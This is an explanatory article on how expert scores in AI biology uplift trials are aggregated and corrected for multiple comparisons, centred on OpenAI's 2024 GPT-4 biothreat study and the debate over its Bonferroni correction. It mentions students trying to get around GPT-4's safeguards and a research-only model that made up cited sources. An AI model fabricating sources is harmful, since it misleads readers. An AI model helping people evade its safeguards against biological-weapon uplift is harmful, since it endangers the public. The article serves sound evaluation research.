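# Score aggregation and multiple-comparison corrections in expert-graded studies of AI uplift in biology

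## How expert scores become a finding of uplift

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task when they have an AI model as well as the resources they already had. This improvement is called uplift. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, or arms, one with the internet and one with both the internet and the model. Everyone attempts the same task, and the researchers compare the results. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. Six of the 16 trials they discussed were about biology, more than any other subject.

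Many uplift studies focus on biology because of the worry that a language model could help someone make a biological weapon they could not have made alone. Researchers cannot test this by letting people try, so in many trials participants only write a plan, which specialists grade. In other trials, participants solve problems at a computer, or novices work in a laboratory with harmless materials. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against comparing uplift figures directly across these kinds of study.

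Measured uplift can be zero or negative, but the word "uplift" presupposes that the model helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect" for that reason.

### Why one arm has only the internet

The earliest work had no internet-only arm for comparison. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. Its organisers concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but they had not checked how far the same students would have got with a search engine. RAND, a policy institute, then ran a version with 45 participants and an internet-only arm. Plans written with a model did not score significantly higher than those from the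 internet-only arm. The difference between the arms, which Peppin and colleagues call the "marginal risk", is what matters for policy.

Keeping AI help out of an internet-only arm is getting harder. Search engines now answer with AI-written text, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, notes that participants can also use a chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug on their own. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, the researchers supplied the laptops and phones and blocked every known AI tool with firewalls. If the internet-only arm gets AI help anyway, and the model is useful, the gap between the arms shrinks and the trial understates the uplift.

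### From a plan to a row of numbers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run several written trials. According to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had only 8 to 10 people. Biodefence experts graded the plans with a rubric, which sets out what a good answer must contain and what each element is worth.

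A rubric usually divides the task into stages, and experts score each stage separately. They may also score each stage on several qualities, called metrics, such as accuracy and completeness. A task with five stages and two metrics then produces ten scores per participant. Anthropic also counted critical failures, meaning errors that would each make the whole plan fail.

Graders should not know which arm a plan came from. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing identifying data from the plans, shuffling them, and checking that graders agree, with a reliability coefficient above 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement). Participants can't be blinded in the same way because they know whether they are using a chatbot, and Paskov and colleagues point out that their expectations about AI may affect the result.

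### Eight plans for a loaf of bread

The researchers now have a table of scores, but they still have several choices to make before they can say whether it shows uplift. In a hypothetical trial, eight people each write a plan for baking a loaf of bread, four with only the internet and four with the internet and a model. A baker scores three stages of each plan from 1 to 10, and the total score is the sum.

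| Person | Arm | Mixing | Proving | Baking | Total (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Internet | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| B | Internet | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| C | Internet | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| D | Internet | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| E | Model | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| F | Model | 8 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| G | Model | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 |
| H | Model | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |

The average total is 15.75 in the internet arm and 19 in the model arm, so the model helps by 3.25 points on average. But the best attempt in the internet arm, A's 27, is 7 points higher than the best in the model arm, E's 20. Someone who wants to know what the model does for a typical baker will compare the averages, and someone who worries about the one person who gets everything right will compare the best attempts.

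Counting successes doesn't settle the comparison either, because the result depends on the threshold. If a plan needs a total of at least 18 to succeed, all four model plans succeed and only one internet plan does. If it needs at least 24, only that internet plan succeeds. Plan F meets the lower threshold with a total of 18, even though its baking score of 2 probably means a loaf that nobody can eat.

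### What the statistics add

A 3.25-point lead with four people in each arm could easily be luck, since the better bakers may have happened to land in the model arm. Statistical tests address this possibility, but people often misread the terms used to report them. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians interpret these terms. They found widespread misunderstanding in every group, including among people with substantial statistical training.

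The *null hypothesis* is the assumption under test, usually that the true effect is 0. Here it is that the model makes no difference to anyone's plan. If so, each person would have earned the same total in either arm, and only the random assignment would have produced the gap. Eight people can be divided into two arms of four in 70 ways, and in 21 of these the model arm is ahead by 3.25 points or more.

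That fraction, 21/70 or 0.30, is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and everything else the test assumes were true. It is often mistaken for the probability that the model is useless, an error that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists first among 25 common misinterpretations.

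The count of 21 includes only divisions in which the model arm is ahead, so this is a *one-sided test*, one that checks for an effect in one direction. A two-sided test would also count leads of that size for the internet arm, which would double the p-value to 0.60.

The *significance level* is the false-alarm rate that the researchers accept, usually 0.05. They are supposed to fix it before they see the data, and they call a result significant if its p-value is at or below it. The bread trial's p-value of 0.30 is far above 0.05, but real results can be much closer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 68.8% of the novices with a model succeeded at a cell-culture task, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the p-value was 0.059.

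A *false positive* is a significant result where there is no real effect. At a significance level of 0.05, at most about 1 in 20 tests of models that give no uplift should produce one. A *false negative* is a real effect that the test misses. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size, so a test with 80% power for some effect misses it 20% of the time. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even when two independent trials of a real effect each have 80% power, there is about a 1 in 3 chance that one will be significant and the other won't, and readers will then think the two conflict.

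The bread trial has very little power. Even if all four model plans had outscored all four internet plans, the one-sided p-value would be 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this method can give.

An *effect size* is the size of the difference, often given in units of the scores' standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. For the bread totals, it is 3.25 divided by 5.4, or about 0.6. This is medium-sized by the usual rules of thumb but far from statistically significant, which is possible because the p-value depends on the number of people as well as the size of the difference.

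A *confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes that are reasonably compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true effect in 95% of repeated uses, provided its assumptions hold. For the bread trial, the standard calculation gives an interval from −6.0 to +12.5 points, so the data are compatible with a model that does considerable harm and with one that turns a poor baker into a good one. I would trust the interval over a bare "not significant" here, because it shows how imprecise an estimate from eight people is. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by contrast, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The exact size of that effect is uncertain, but the whole interval lies well above 1, the value for no difference.

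### Three meanings of "threshold"

People in this field use the word "threshold" for three unrelated numbers or standards, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A gap in scores is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Significance does not measure whether the plans were any good.

A cut-off score is the mark above which researchers count a single plan as a success, such as 18 out of 30 for bread, or 8 out of 10 in OpenAI's study of GPT-4.

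A risk threshold is the amount of uplift, or the level of performance, at which a developer or regulator has cause to act. Deciding whether a model has crossed one takes judgement that a p-value cannot replace. Anthropic, for example, treated its model Claude Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it did not cross the "CB-2" threshold, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the same decision for a later model, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but objected that it relied heavily on the subjective judgements of a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten.

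A trial can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. With thousands of participants, a gain of a tenth of a point could be statistically significant even if hardly any plans reached the cut-off score and nobody saw a reason to act.

### The choices between the scores and the verdict

Someone has to decide the following before a table of expert scores can become a sentence about uplift:

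- Whether to combine the stages into one total score per person or test each stage separately. A total can conceal a failure like F's. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for several well-defined measurements of success along a protocol.
- Whether to compare the arms' averages or their best attempts. The gap can be large outside invented examples too. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 answer a set of creative biology questions by itself, the model's mean score was 0.45, but taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raised it to 0.81.
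- Whether to use the scores as they stand or apply a cut-off and count successes, and if so, where to put it.
- How many tests to correct for. Three tests of a useless model give three chances of a false positive, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is about 14% at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the level by the number of tests, here to about 0.017.
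- Which significance level to start from. The convention is 0.05, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects.

The stricter level requires more participants. The same guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better information. For a two-sided test with 80% power, a common approximation for the number of people needed in each arm is 2(*a* + 0.84)²/*d*², where *d* is the effect size and *a* is 1.96 for a level of 0.05 or 2.81 for 0.005. With *d* at 0.4, this gives about 98 people per arm at 0.05 and about 167 at 0.005. The median trial in Paskov and colleagues' sample had 110 participants in total.

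These decisions can change a study's conclusion. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) found no statistically significant uplift from GPT-4, but reports in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if the study had tested only the total score and so made no correction for multiple comparisons.

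## OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4: design, scores and tests

OpenAI published the study on 31 January 2024. The company wanted a "tripwire", a test that would warn it when a model might be making dangerous biological information easier to get. The researchers therefore measured access to information about known threats. They did not test whether anyone could carry out the laboratory work, or whether GPT-4 could help invent a new threat.

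GPT-4 is long out of date, and the result is a poor guide to current models. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with newer models outperformed experts who had only the internet. OpenAI later classified its ChatGPT Agent system as having "High" capability in biology, according to *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit NTI. The 2024 study is still worth examining because OpenAI described its scoring and tests at some length and disclosed that a simpler analysis would have given a different answer.

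### Two cohorts and two versions of GPT-4

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. People in the internet-only arm could use databases, articles, search engines and their existing knowledge, but would be disqualified for using any generative AI, including the AI answers built into search engines.

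OpenAI limited the study to 100 people because of cost, time and the risk of spreading dangerous information. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the experts were paid $100 an hour. Each time such a study is run, a new group of people learns something about biological weapons. All the participants were US citizens or permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check and signed a non-disclosure agreement.

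Experts in the model arm used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered hazardous questions directly. Students in that arm used the standard version, which sometimes refused. These experts worked at a secure site, where proctors confiscated their phones and watched their screens.

This means the study can't separate at least two possible reasons for the difference between the experts' gain and the students'. Experts might gain more because they know enough to ask better questions, or because their model never refused to answer. The effect of the refusals is hard to judge. A simple text search found a refusal in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. But when OpenAI had GPT-4 look for refusals and technical errors together, it flagged 28 responses from students and 17 from experts, a much narrower gap. OpenAI also noticed students spending a fair amount of time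 trying to get around the safeguards.

The research-only model also cited sources more readily than the standard model, though it had made some of them up. In one example, it listed 18 items where the standard model listed 10. Around half of the students used a language model every day, compared with very few of the experts.

None of this undermines the comparison within a cohort. The 25 experts with GPT-4 and the 25 without came from the same pool, worked under the same supervision, and were assigned to their groups at random. However, the experts' result comes from a version of GPT-4 that the public never had.

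The students were also atypical undergraduates. Their median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or to compare the two cohorts, but on the same page it says that GPT-4 brought the students up to the experts' baseline on two of the five tasks.

In a later study, OpenAI separated the effect of expertise from that of model version. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it randomly assigned both experts and novices to one of three arms: the internet, the standard GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o that did not refuse. Readers can therefore see whether the unrestricted model helps novices as much as it helps experts. However, the card gives pass rates, while the earlier study's main results are differences in average scores, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly.

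People in the model arm did not have to use GPT-4. Some never opened it, and others relied on it entirely and visited no websites. OpenAI counted everyone in their assigned arm, which is the usual practice in randomised trials because people who choose to use a tool may differ from people who don't. The study therefore estimates the effect of having GPT-4 available. If the model was useful, the effect of using it was probably somewhat larger.

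### Five tasks, five metrics and one main grader

The study divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote one task for each stage, and every participant attempted all five in random order. Sessions lasted up to five hours. The median participant took about three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time.

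Each of the five tasks concerned a different biological agent and a different process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. Any total of a participant's five scores should therefore be read as a summary of performance on separate problems, not on parts of a single one.

OpenAI measured performance on five metrics. Graders scored three of them from 1 to 10:

- *Accuracy* measured whether the answer included all the key steps, with 10 meaning that the participant had completed the task successfully. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced ones that depended on it.
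- *Completeness* measured whether the answer included the practical details needed to carry those steps out.
- *Innovation* measured whether the participant had found new approaches, including ones the rubric's writers had not anticipated.

The other two metrics needed no grader. They were the time each task took and the participant's own rating of its difficulty.

Gryphon also wrote a rubric for each task, based on what an ideal answer would contain. A virologist with more than ten years' experience of assessing threats scored the answers without seeing which arm they came from. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI ran a third check with a model. The 100 participants, five tasks and three graded metrics produced about 1,500 scores, and one person made the initial judgement for nearly all of them.

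Confirming a colleague's score is usually a weaker check than scoring the same answer from scratch, because a grader who sees a 7 may just accept it. OpenAI doesn't report how often the two experts disagreed, so we can't tell whether the grading would meet the 0.70 reliability standard in the later guidelines on AI trials. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because answers from the model arm tended to be longer and more detailed, and a grader could have guessed where some of them came from.

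OpenAI kept the five stages and the collaboration with Gryphon for its later work, but some of that work had no human participants. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), models answered long questions about the five stages by themselves. Another model, o1-preview, graded the answers, after OpenAI had checked its agreement with a biosecurity expert and adjusted the rubric. Model grading, which had been the last of three checks in the 2024 study, now produced the score.

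### The mean gains

The table gives the difference between the model arm and the internet arm in each cohort. For accuracy and completeness, a positive number means that people with GPT-4 scored higher.

| Metric | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1–10) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (1–10) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation (1–10) | No trend; low scores in both arms | No trend; low scores in both arms |
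| Time taken | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
| Self-rated difficulty | No significant difference or clear trend | No significant difference or clear trend |

The accuracy gains appear to be averages over the five tasks. If so, experts with GPT-4 scored about 4.4 points higher out of 50 than experts without it, and students scored about 1.25 points higher. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 on almost every task in both cohorts, so the gains did not come from one unusual task.

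The completeness gains are harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that language models write at length, whereas someone working from websites may find a detail, recognise its importance and still not write it down. Some of the gain may therefore reflect how much participants recorded rather than how much they found out. This problem affects accuracy scores less, but participants would still lose accuracy points for leaving out a step they knew.

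The low innovation scores may be due more to the tasks than to GPT-4. Participants could get full marks for accuracy with well-known methods, so they had little reason to look for new ones.

OpenAI did not know whether a gain of 0.88 points mattered in practice, so it counted the answers that scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. The model arm had more of them on almost every task, but again there was no statistically significant difference.

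### How OpenAI tested the differences

OpenAI used one-sided t-tests for its main analysis. A t-test divides the gap between two averages by the gap that chance would typically produce, given how widely the scores vary and how many people there are. For the loaf-of-bread trial in the previous section, this ratio is 3.25 divided by 3.80, or about 0.86. With eight people, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires a ratio of at least 1.94, so the bread result is not significant.

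OpenAI then repeated the analysis with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores. The test is based on how often a person from one arm outscores a person from the other. In the bread trial, the model plans score higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairings, and that count would still be 12 if the best baker had scored 21 instead of 27. The test is therefore a useful check on whether a t-test result depends on a few extreme scores or on the shape of the distribution.

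OpenAI ran a test for each combination of metric, task and cohort. It does not report the number of tests, but five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50. None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction, and the Mann–Whitney tests gave the same result.

The text doesn't state the original significance level or the number OpenAI divided it by. With the usual level of 0.05, the threshold for each p-value would be 0.001 if OpenAI corrected for all 50 tests, or 0.01 if it corrected only for the five accuracy tests within one cohort.

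The choice matters a lot with groups this small. In a one-sided t-test with 25 people in each arm, a gap has to be about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant at 0.05, about 0.68 at 0.01 and about 0.92 at 0.001. By the usual rules of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so under the strictest of these corrections even a gap of 0.8 on a single task would not have been significant. OpenAI listed this as a limitation, writing that its sample allowed it to detect "only very large effect sizes". It also warned against relying on significance tests alone when a missed danger could do more harm than a false alarm.

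The text also doesn't give p-values for these main tests. A table of uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) gives a p-value of 0.64 for RAND's earlier trial, so readers can tell that RAND's result was nowhere near significant. OpenAI instead wrote that "none of the differences were statistically significant", which could describe a p-value of 0.64 or 0.002.

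### What footnote C says

OpenAI ends its summary of the accuracy results by stating that the differences were not statistically significant. In footnote C to that sentence, it adds that the difference would be significant if OpenAI had "only assessed total accuracy, and therefore did not adjust for multiple comparisons".

This statement covers only accuracy, not total completeness or all five metrics combined. It also doesn't imply that the difference on any single task would have been significant without the correction. The comparison OpenAI had in mind adds up the tasks and runs one test instead of several, which both averages out some of the luck in each score and removes the need for a Bonferroni correction.

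The footnote gives no p-value, and it is unclear which participants it covers. Just before it, the main text reports two differences, one for students and one for experts, and describes "these differences" as not significant. The footnote refers only to "this difference", which could mean the difference for experts, for students, or for all 100 participants together.

The students' gap of 0.25 points is very unlikely to have been statistically significant on its own. If OpenAI had used a one-sided t-test at the 0.05 level, as seems natural from the rest of its analysis, the gap would have to be at least 0.47 standard deviations to reach significance, so the standard deviation could be at most about 0.5 points. Roughly two-thirds of the students in each arm would then need an average accuracy within half a point of their arm's mean, which would be remarkably little variation on a scale from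 1 to 10.

A significant result is much more plausible for the experts, whose gap of 0.88 points would be significant with any standard deviation up to about 1.9. It is also plausible for all 100 participants together, whose average gain of about 0.57 points would be significant with a standard deviation up to about 1.7. The footnote therefore probably refers to either the experts or all participants. The text doesn't make clear which, but the raw data that OpenAI posted with the study should.

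If only the experts' total was significant, the finding applies to trained biologists using a model without safeguards. A significant result for all 100 participants would sound more general, but the experts' larger gain could still account for most of the effect.

### OpenAI's conclusion and the first headlines

At the top of the page, OpenAI wrote that "GPT‑4 provides at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy" and that the uplift was too small to be conclusive. In the more specific and more worrying discussion further down, the company interpreted its results to mean that research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". "At most a mild uplift" sounds like an upper limit on the effect, while "may increase" leaves its size open. The second wording fits the evidence better, because tests that could detect only very large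 effects can't rule out a moderate one.

The press mostly reported that GPT-4 added little risk. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* appeared on the day the study was published and included comments from Aleksander Madry, who led the OpenAI team. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called the finding good news, "sort of", and also noted that OpenAI had found that dangerous information was relatively easy to get without AI.

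Other outlets reported the lack of statistical significance as evidence of safety. Business Insider's *ChatGPT probably won't help create biological weapons, OpenAI says* (2024) said the boost was not significant enough "to indicate any real increase in risk". Quartz went further and reported that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats. OpenAI had not claimed this, and a non-significant result from groups of 25 could not have established it.

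Several reports also got the design or the numbers wrong:

- Bloomberg and Business Insider described everyone in the model arm as having the less restricted GPT-4, although only the experts had it. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* got this right.
- Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won't Make a Bioweapon* turned the experts' 0.88 points into "an 8.8% increase in accuracy". The percentage increase depends on the starting score, and a rise from 5 to 5.88, for example, would be almost 18%. Gizmodo also described the five unconnected tasks as one plan from start to finish.
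- VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation* reported no significant improvement "except for a slight increase in accuracy for the student-level group". Neither cohort's gain was significant in OpenAI's analysis, and the experts' was more than three times as large as the students'.

The footnote got little attention at first. Bloomberg, Gizmodo and The Decoder did not mention it. The Verge did, in *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, which argued that the "mild" finding seemed to hold only when OpenAI adjusted the data in a certain way. It also said that GPT-4 had given "all participants" a statistically significant advantage in total accuracy, a sentence the blogger Ben Werdmuller shared with the comment "Ah, superb?" The footnote can be read that way, but OpenAI's wording doesn't establish it.

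The first detailed critique came from Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, who argued that OpenAI should not have applied the correction. His complaint about the missing p-value was fair, but he was wrong that the company had not named its statistical test. The appendix names both the t-test and the Mann–Whitney test.

By March the coverage was more careful. Walsh warned that neither OpenAI's findings nor RAND's "should be considered conclusive", and reported the dispute over the correction. But Walsh still overstated the footnote by writing that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant", when OpenAI had said this only of total accuracy.

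Researchers have mostly repeated only the conclusion that the gain was not statistically significant. Peppin and colleagues listed the study in December 2024 under "No statistically significant uplift", and Chan and colleagues still described the gain in September 2026 as "at most a mild, non-significant uplift".

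## Correcting for many comparisons, and the dispute over the correction

If GPT-4 had helped no one in OpenAI's study, a single test at the 0.05 level would still have had a 5% chance of finding uplift. OpenAI seems to have run 50 tests. If they were independent, the chance of at least one falsely finding uplift would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests, called the *family*. For *m* independent tests at significance level α, the rate is 1 − (1 − α)^*m*. This is about 23% for five tests at 0.05 and 40% for ten.

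The 92% figure is too high for OpenAI's study, because its tests were not independent. Each participant did all five tasks, and someone who writes an accurate answer has probably written a fairly complete one too. Related tests tend to produce their false positives together, which lowers the chance that a study has at least one. If all 50 tests were copies of the same test, that chance would be 5%.

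### Where Bonferroni's division comes from

The Bonferroni correction relies on the fact that the chance of at least one of several things happening is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If a researcher runs *m* tests of a useless model, each with a false-alarm rate of α/*m*, the chance of any false alarm is at most *m* × α/*m*, which is α. With 50 tests and an α of 0.05, each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.001, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. Pan (2013), in *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies*, gives this derivation and adds that the method is conservative and has low power.

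The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, so it covers OpenAI's overlapping ones. But when tests overlap a lot, adding up their separate chances of a false positive counts the same chance result several times. The true family-wise error rate is then well below 5%, and the researchers have used a stricter threshold than they needed.

OpenAI could also have split the 0.05 unequally, giving 0.04 to the test of experts' total accuracy and dividing the remaining 0.01 among the other tests, as long as it decided this before seeing the scores. The guarantee would have been the same, and the most important test would have lost very little power.

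Some researchers multiply the p-values by the number of tests instead of dividing the significance level, which gives the same result. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) does this for a cancer drug study that compared two groups of patients on ten characteristics, and turns a p-value of 0.35 into 3.5. If the groups differed only by luck, we would expect about 3.5 of the ten characteristics to have p-values of 0.35 or lower. The 3.5 is therefore an expected count, not a probability, which is why it can be greater than 1.

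### Two less strict methods

Suppose a larger bread trial scores five stages and runs one test for each. The table lists the invented p-values in order and compares them with the thresholds from three methods, each applied at the 0.05 level.

| Stage | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 0.004 | 0.010: significant | 0.010: significant | 0.010: significant |
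| Kneading | 0.011 | 0.010: no | 0.0125: significant | 0.020: significant |
| Mixing | 0.020 | 0.010: no | 0.0167: no, so stop | 0.030: significant |
| Proving | 0.045 | 0.010: no | Not tested | 0.040: no |
| Shaping | 0.300 | 0.010: no | Not tested | 0.050: no |

Without any correction, four stages would be significant. Bonferroni leaves one.

Holm's method, from 1979, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The threshold can rise because a false positive is only possible where the model makes no difference. If baking passes the first test and the model does help with baking, only four tests remain that could give a false positive, so dividing by four is enough. If the model doesn't help with baking, a false positive has already happened, which the strict first threshold made unlikely. Holm's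 method gives the same 5% guarantee as Bonferroni and never produces fewer significant results, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except that it is simpler.

Holm's method wouldn't have changed OpenAI's result, though. It starts with the Bonferroni threshold, and if no p-value is below that, it stops immediately.

The method that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995 instead controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the share of significant results that are false positives, averaged over many repetitions of the study. The method compares the smallest of five p-values with one-fifth of 0.05, the next with two-fifths, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. A result can therefore count as significant even if it misses its own threshold. If the p-values for mixing and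 proving had been 0.032 and 0.038, mixing would have missed its threshold of 0.030, but both would have counted because proving would have met its threshold of 0.040.

The two approaches can give quite different results on real data. *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn* tested 141 hypotheses about AI models trained on biological data, of which 84 passed Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure and 67 passed Bonferroni. *Large scale meta-analysis of preclinical toxicity data for target characterisation* started with 364 significant associations, and only 38 survived Bonferroni. The paper suggested controlling the false discovery rate instead, since the aim was to find leads worth following up.

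*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used the Benjamini-Hochberg method in its analysis of participants' written responses. It treated each metric as a separate family and corrected across the benchmarks within each family.

This method might have suited OpenAI's "tripwire" well. If a model helps with nothing, every significant result is false, so even one significant result makes the false share 100%. Keeping the average false share to at most 5% therefore means that a useless model triggers the tripwire at most 5% of the time, the same protection that Bonferroni gives. The method is more lenient than Bonferroni only when some of the effects are real. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related ones.

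It could also have changed the result. Suppose the ten accuracy tests, five for each cohort, all had p-values between 0.001 and 0.01. None would pass Bonferroni in a family of 50, but all ten would pass Benjamini and Hochberg, because the threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value is 10/50 of 0.05, or 0.01. OpenAI's written results don't show whether anything like this happened.

### Which tests belong to the family

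The choice of which tests to put in a family determines the threshold, but nobody has a formula for making it. The table shows some options for OpenAI's study. The last column gives the power of a one-sided t-test with 25 people in each arm if the true effect is half a standard deviation.

| Family | Tests | Threshold | Power of each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 54% |
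| Accuracy on each task, one cohort | 5 | 0.01 | 27% |
| Accuracy on each task, both cohorts | 10 | 0.005 | 19% |
| Every metric and task, both cohorts | 50 | 0.001 | 8% |

In the largest family, a test would miss a medium-sized effect more than 90% of the time. Restoring 80% power would take about 125 people per arm, compared with about 50 for a single test at 0.05.

Of the 50 tests, 20 covered time taken and self-rated difficulty, and another 10 covered innovation. These had little to do with the danger, but they made the threshold for significance stricter. With only accuracy and completeness in the family, the threshold would have been 0.0025. Including the students' tests also made it stricter, although those tests don't change what the experts wrote. A p-value of 0.008 for the experts on one task is significant in a family of five tests, but not in a family of ten that includes the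 students' tests.

The loss of power is less severe for someone who only wants to know whether the model helps with any of the tasks. If the model improved accuracy by half a standard deviation on all five tasks, one cohort's five tests at the 0.01 level would have between a 27% and a 79% chance of producing at least one significant result. The higher figure assumes the tests are independent, and the lower assumes they all succeed or fail together.

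### Marcus's case

In *Diving deep into OpenAI's new study on LLM's and bioweapons*, from February 2024, Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have corrected at all. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The study had one obvious question, which was there before the data: does a language model make people more accurate?
2. The Bonferroni correction is for "fishing expeditions", in which researchers run a great many unrelated tests with no clear hypothesis and then report the one that worked.
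3. OpenAI was not fishing, so no correction was due. It should have combined the accuracy scores and run one t-test, which footnote C implies would have been significant.

Marcus concluded that OpenAI had done the reverse of *p-hacking*, the practice of trying tests until one is significant. He thought it had hidden a real result, probably by accident, by applying a needless correction. He also argued that the experts' gains all pointed the same way, like five coins all coming up tails, and that on one task four times as many experts reached the cut-off score with GPT-4 as without it. A friend of his with statistical expertise, guessing from the direction of the differences, predicted that a more sophisticated test would find a "massively significant" effect, but had not run the test.

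Marcus's mistaken complaint that OpenAI had not named its test doesn't affect the rest of his argument.

### Was there one obvious question?

Accuracy is probably the closest of the five metrics to what OpenAI cared about, and OpenAI lists it first among both its metrics and its findings. But OpenAI did not name accuracy as its primary endpoint, the one outcome that would decide the study's main conclusion. It announced five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts, and tested every combination the same way.

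Completeness is also a reasonable metric to choose, since a plan with the right steps but no practical details isn't much use. Someone who chooses accuracy still has to decide between the experts, the students and all 100 participants. Two metrics and three groups make six tests, and somebody could call any of them the obvious one. With six independent tests, a useless model would have a 26% chance of at least one significant result. These six overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

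Marcus chose total accuracy after OpenAI had revealed that it would be significant. He gave a sensible reason, but we can't know what he would have chosen if only total completeness had been significant. Picking a test after seeing the results is a kind of selection, even when the person is honest and the test is good.

*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* treats choices like this as a multiple-testing problem, and its method would suit OpenAI's data better than Bonferroni does. Researchers run every reasonable analysis and note the smallest p-value. Then, thousands of times, they shuffle the labels showing which participants had the model, rerun all the analyses, and note the smallest p-value again. The real result is significant if its smallest p-value is lower than about 95% of the shuffled ones. Each participant's scores stay together in the shuffle, which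 preserves the overlap between the analyses. Six nearly identical tests therefore require a threshold only slightly stricter than one test does.

Marcus recommended a follow-up with more experts and "a single preregistered test", meaning one that the researchers publicly commit to in advance. That would completely answer the objection for a new study, but the old study can't be preregistered retrospectively.

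### Are corrections only for fishing expeditions?

Planned tests can need correcting too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, mostly by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, describes a much larger study, in which 527 non-experts planned attacks, 139 of them biological. Experts graded the plans on accuracy, completeness and several estimates of the chance of success. Amazon counted the model as giving "material uplift" if it passed on any one of these metrics.

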